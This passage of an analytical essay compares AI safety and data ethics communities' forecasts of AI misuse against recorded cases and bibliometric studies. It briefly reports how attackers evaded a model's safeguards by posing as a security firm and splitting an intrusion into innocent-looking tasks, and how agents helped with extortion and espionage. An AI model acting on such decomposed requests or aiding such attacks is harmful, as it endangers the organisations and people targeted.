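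The study covered cases that journalists had noticed, so it provides little evidence about personal messages that only the recipient saw. It also compares the cost of making one item, whereas Brundage and colleagues had worried about people making thousands. It is still good evidence that fake videos did not transform elections in 2024.

The companies' own reports show a similar pattern. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda campaigns, and that these networks mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. It also estimated that people asked ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. OpenAI can see only activity on its own service, and its reports miss users who hide their purpose well.

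Recent experiments give more reason for concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive, and the most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

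But a propagandist also has to get people to talk to the chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue covertly against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion, which people find most frightening, seems to work much less well than open persuasion. The 2018 forecasts about persuasion may still prove right, because the strongest results come from systems that did not exist during the 2024 elections.

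### Attackers with agents

Cyberattacks barely appeared in the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected. But in August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The agent helped with the break-ins, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Brundage and colleagues had predicted much of this seven years earlier, including the use of AI to estimate victims' wealth and willingness to pay, and to automate the dialogue with people whose data criminals were holding to ransom.

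In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used AI agents to target about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Some of the AI's output was false, including passwords that did not work. Some security experts complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account.

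AI also helped less capable attackers. Amazon reported in February 2026 that someone with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The victims had left the firewalls' controls exposed to the internet behind weak passwords, and the attacker usually moved on when a target was better defended. This is the expansion of existing threats that the 2018 report predicted.

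The report correctly predicted the kind of attack but expected it too early. Its five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, when the available models could not yet run most of an attack by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the marginal risk from automated hacking was still reasonable in early 2024, but better models soon made it outdated.

The practitioners' tools were almost useless against these attacks. Breaking down a model's error rates by age or skin type would not have helped a hospital whose records were stolen by one of the model's users. O'Reilly's checklist covers abuse, but not how many more attacks the product would make possible or whether defenders could keep up.

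### Police forces and armies

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's camera. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after false matches. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software.

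Data ethics practitioners had good reason to expect this. Williams is black, and *Gender Shades* and follow-up work had shown that commercial face analysis was less accurate for darker-skinned people.

Nobody has a comparable count for armies, which keep most of their uses of AI secret. The best-known case is disputed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an American system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

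Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

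It would therefore be wrong to say that AI chose the school. If the cause was old information, a person working without AI could have made the same mistake. The campaign averaged at least one target every 86 seconds, but that pace does not prove that people failed to check the targets, because many analysts can work at once. It is still unclear whether the system led people to approve more targets than they could properly check.

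In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had warned about using commercial AI models for military intelligence and targeting. They argued that discussion of dangerous uses had concentrated on whether AI might help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, where mistakes kill civilians. They thought commercial models made matters worse because the models contain personal information that can help to track people, and have weaknesses that an enemy could use to attack any military system built on them. They concluded that it might be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

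Their claim about emphasis is easy to support. The usual thresholds in companies' safety frameworks don't cover a lawful army using a model as agreed. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses while it was developing tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons.

It is harder to show that one concern caused the neglect of the other. Companies also had commercial and patriotic reasons to sell to armies, and would probably have done so even if nobody had mentioned viruses. Safety researchers had not overlooked military AI either, since the 2018 report discussed attacks on autonomous weapons. But the report had no category for harm by an institution that breaks no rule and believes it is defending people.

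Data ethics practitioners had a better record of objecting to misuse than AI safety researchers, but they objected through protest, as Google's employees did over drone targeting, rather than through tools such as datasheets. LAION told users in its datasheet not to use the collection for military tasks, but nobody could enforce this.

### The forecasts against the record

Some of these misses resulted from how a community defined the problem. Brundage and colleagues were studying intentional harm, so they would not have included a wrongful arrest even if they had foreseen it. Other misses came from poor evidence or unlucky timing, and a better forecast within the same definition could have avoided them. In the table, "definition" marks the first kind.

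| Recorded misuse | AI safety community | Data ethics practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Knew of them, but prepared mainly for deception (poor data on who was being harmed) | Asked about abuse, but relied on developers who wanted to prevent it (definition) |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Expected attackers to corrupt data, not collectors to gather crimes by accident (definition) | Warned of explicit images, but missed the illegal ones (poor data) |
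| Election deepfakes | Foresaw them, but expected too much of the early ones (poor data on persuasion) | Had tools for consent and data, not for lies by outsiders (definition) |
| Voice fraud | Foresaw it | Had little to protect victims who never used the product (definition) |
| Floods of cheap content | Mostly missed it, since few of the users were attacking anyone (definition) | Mostly missed it, since each item looked harmless (definition) |
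| Cyberattacks with AI agents | Foresaw them, but too early (bad luck with timing) | Had no measure of what attackers gained (definition) |
| Wrongful arrests | Left them to others (definition) | Foresaw them |
| Military targeting | Saw the danger of autonomous weapons, but not of lawful customers making mistakes (definition) | Protested, but their checklists did not ask whether to build the system (definition) |

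## Why the framings differed

Much of the misuse that each community missed fell outside its definition of the subject, so better data alone would not have helped. The communities settled on their definitions in 2017 and 2018, and at least five differences between the two communities might explain why those definitions diverged.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Systems studied | Practitioners wrote about honest mistakes because they reviewed single-task products, so they should write more about attackers once they review general-purpose models |
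| Parent disciplines | People trained in statistics, law or social science ask different questions from people trained in security, philosophy or machine learning, even about the same system |
| Position | People in product teams write for colleagues, while advisers to laboratories and governments write about strangers, so a change of job should change the framing |
| Funding and social networks | A framing spreads through grants and friendships, and shifts when the money does |
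| Moral priorities | People who care most about justice for particular groups disagree with people who care most about avoiding catastrophe, even when they share systems, training and jobs |

These five explanations overlap. A foundation that fears catastrophe may pay philosophers to advise governments about general-purpose models, and all five would then predict the same report. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different framings, such as when a critic borrows a method from the other side.

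### Three counts of published papers

Three teams have measured the gap between the communities in published research. Each had to decide which papers belonged to which community, and those decisions produced some of the results.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and under 10% both. They then linked the people who had written papers together and found that 83% of the links joined members of the same community.

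The method guarantees part of that figure. Authors are labeled by the keywords in their papers, and a joint paper counts toward each co-author's label. An author with only safety keywords therefore cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics keywords, because that paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Every link between the communities must run through people who use both vocabularies, and they made up 51% of authors with two or more papers.

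Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few brokers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of them. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. A few prolific authors connect much of the network however it is labelled, and the divide adds only a little to their importance. The evidence that the two communities are far apart is somewhat better, since 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

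Silva and Oduro had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Definitions also explain part of this gap. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, and did not count catastrophic risk alone as such a harm. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore be among the 89% that mention no harm to society. Silva and Oduro call their definitions a design choice, and they added a check that does not depend on them. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm caused by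 safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English.

A different definition can change how large the two communities look relative to each other. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers. Silva and Oduro, who did not count general work on robustness and explainability as safety, found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is at odds with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Under that definition, every ethics paper would be a safety paper and there would be no divide to explain.

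Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,550 papers as ethics or safety by their source. The 1,770 ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at two similar conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier survey, 35 laboratories and institutes, and some individual researchers. Sorting by source avoids arguments over how to classify single papers, but it made some difference between the groups certain, because it compared people who had chosen an ethics conference with people at institutions known for safety.

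The conference papers in these studies start in 2018 or 2020, too late to show how the framings arose. Co-authorship also cannot show whether people came to think alike by working together or chose to work together because they already thought alike.

### When practitioners got general-purpose models

General-purpose models led practitioners to think somewhat more about attackers, as one would expect if single-task products had kept them from doing so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers covered malicious use only briefly, and mainly from 2024 onwards, on subjects such as deepfake impersonation and ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. One would expect papers prompted by ChatGPT to appear about then, a year or two after its release.

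Companies that sell software changed too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft probes both the safety and the security of its products. The paper has its own scheme for describing threats, but it also covers what the company calls responsible AI harms, which it reports are pervasive and difficult to measure.

Data ethics also influenced AI safety research. OpenAI's study of bias in GPT-2 was an early example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of abstracts year by year and found safety papers becoming more like ethics papers, rather than the reverse. They warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all abstracts sound more alike.

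The systems explain much less about how the disagreement began, because both framings were in place by February 2018, a year before GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues imagined attacks with fairly narrow systems, including a cleaning robot, drones and voice imitators, and still asked who might use them and why. Face-swapping software does only one thing, yet people abused it from the start. Safety researchers may have been thinking about future general-purpose systems, but that would not explain why most practitioners weren't.

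The two communities also sometimes asked different questions about the same subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers discussed open-weight models mainly in connection with liability and accountability, while safety papers studied how people could misuse them. Both communities want to explain how models reach their outputs, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help people hold someone accountable after a failure, and safety researchers want explanations that help prevent the failure.

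### Training and method

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI ethics to engineering and computing ethics, among other traditions, with branches in sociology, economics, information science and philosophy. They trace AI safety to philosophers and futurists who discussed superintelligence on mailing lists, and to machine-learning researchers who later turned some of those worries into technical problems. Philosophers worked on both sides, so the kind of evidence people learned to use probably explains the different framings better than their degrees do.

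The two fields differed greatly in the evidence they used. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 10% of ethics papers studied people and 5% audited a system, compared with 1% and 0.4% of safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found that safety researchers almost never used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design or judge it.

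The subjects of the safety papers suggest that researchers' training mattered more than fear of catastrophe. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming, or training models to behave as intended. Deception by models, methods of controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 of the 2,182 papers, and only one was mainly about biological risk. This count understates how much work exists on these dangers, because much of it appears outside conferences, in reports by laboratories and organisations such as RAND. Still, a typical safety paper looks a lot like any other machine-learning paper. Silva and Oduro did not measure how often ordinary papers at the same conferences mention harm to society, so 11% might be high by comparison.

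Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closest to testing whether training or moral priorities explain the difference. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and asked them to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious the risks were but disagreed more about how to study them. For a serious current problem, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people an estimated 0.74 points more useful than methods without human subjects, compared with about 0.42 points for technical researchers. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines.

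Some of the difference has more to do with cost than belief. In follow-up interviews, one researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Reputation also matters to some researchers. One in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. People who want nothing to do with the other community probably skipped the conference, so the survey may overstate how much researchers agree about the risks.

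Some researchers have also used methods associated with the other group without adopting the moral priorities that usually go with them. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of the pause letter, later borrowed threat modelling from computer security and applied it to sexual deepfakes as well as hacking. Joanna Bryson co-wrote both a study of bias in text and the 2018 report on malicious use. The two used quite different methods, though her values presumably did not change much in the year between them.

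Practitioners could think of attackers without help from the safety community, since the O'Reilly checklist starts with a question about abuse. But the checklist lacks a way to work out who the attacker is and what the product would add to the attack. Computer security already had a method for this, the threat model.

### Inside and outside the company

Data ethics practitioners and AI safety researchers had different jobs, so they wrote for different readers. DrivenData wrote a checklist for colleagues who would read it in good faith. Brundage et al. advised governments and research laboratories, which could prepare for an attack but could not correct every careless engineer.

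Position does not seem to have decided the whole framing. Microsoft's experience suggests that product teams also find threat models useful, and *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in organisations, describes them as a common guide to which harms and groups of users a team should consider.

People who changed jobs provide mixed evidence on whether employers shaped the framings. After Irene Solaiman moved from OpenAI to Hugging Face, she wrote more about who can study a model and who can afford to run it. But she still treated the developer's loss of control over misuse as a drawback of openness.

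The data ethics community's checklists hardly covered harmful intended use, although some of its members wrote about little else. Where members worked helps explain the difference. Virginia Eubanks studied welfare systems from outside and could object to their purpose. An employee on a product team usually joins a project after a manager has approved it, and can more easily ask how to build the product than whether to build it. The AT&T data scientists who refused an assignment were unusual.

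The people who do this work inside companies also often have little power. *Organization Matters* cites earlier findings that fairness reviews and bias audits fall disproportionately on marginalised employees, who volunteer for them and seldom advance their careers by doing so. Volunteers are not well placed to stop a sale, and Google's employees ended a military contract only by acting together.

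### Money and social ties

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that several overlapping groups merged into a single AI safety community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. As an illustration, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on superintelligence, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on a forum in her spare time.

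Donors paid for much of this. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the Asilomar meeting. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the foundation's staff, lists recipients including research training programmes, university groups and the careers service 80,000 Hours. The foundation could therefore support a person from university group to first job.

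Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that funders and researchers in London and the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and homes. Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder, which makes its criticism of these close ties more credible. David Krueger, a professor cited in the article, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

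Funding explains the growth of the AI safety community better than it explains the community's ideas. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history on LessWrong built from a dataset of 323 events, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.2 million in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 total was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI in March, a month after the Oxford workshop. Earlier donors had paid for the institutes that organised the workshop, so money did help, but the basic worry about powerful AI was already more than a decade old.

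Grant totals are also a poor guide to how much research a topic gets. According to the same history, interpretability received about $1 million in itemised grants, yet it is the largest subject in Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Companies' own spending complicates this comparison, because their interpretability researchers don't need grants. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quoted by Transformer, attributes the subject's popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders and employers can influence a field through prestige as well as money.

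The safety community's reasoning also resembled its funders'. Campos and Schiff explain that these funders compare what happened after a grant with what would have happened without it. Assessments of marginal risk make the same comparison for the release of a model. But Kapoor and colleagues took their version of marginal risk from computer security and earlier policy work, so the resemblance does not show that the idea came from funders.

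Nobody has studied the data ethics community in as much depth as the safety community. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left it out, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that no equivalent research exists. But it had funders and networks of its own. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the main ethics conference, some participants objected that people from large technology companies held key positions there, and one said that certain questions were hard to ask in industrial research. A researcher who looked only at the safety community could easily overstate the influence of its friendships and donors.

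### Moral priorities

Some prominent people do rank future threats to humanity above present harms, as the stereotype suggests. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

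Silva and Oduro give the fullest moral explanation. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. They therefore expected safety research to leave out harm to Black people, and stated beforehand which results would count against their explanation. The results supported it. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But the numbers might be similar if machine-learning researchers had simply learned to write about models instead of people.

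Differences in forecasts are also easy to mistake for differences in values. Two people can care equally about discrimination and extinction but choose different work because one thinks extinction is far more likely. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers from different disciplines gave similar ratings to the same dangers, which suggests that their values may be closer than they appear in public disputes. However, people can call two dangers serious without ranking them, and moral priorities matter most when someone has to choose between them.

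Frontier safety frameworks reflect a choice about which risks get thresholds. A company that writes one can test the same model for bias and for help with biological weapons, using the same staff and much the same equipment, but most frameworks set a threshold only for the weapons risk. Whether the speed and permanence of a pandemic justify that difference is a moral question that more facts about the model can't settle.

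### Origins and later changes

Differences in professional training best explain how the framings began, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The people who drafted the data ethics codes and checklists were mostly data scientists, who looked for errors, bias and missing consent. The people at Oxford included security specialists, and they looked for attackers. The first group was also trying to help colleagues finish a product, while the second was advising people who had to prepare for products built by others.

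Social ties and money probably kept the communities apart after that, and made the safety community much larger. The original ideas are harder to attribute to donors. General-purpose models then brought the methods closer, because a company with a chatbot has to consider both biased answers and use by fraudsters. If this account is right, the difference in methods should keep shrinking as more people work on the same models. The disagreement about which harms should stop a release could last much longer, since people who use the same tests can still want different thresholds.
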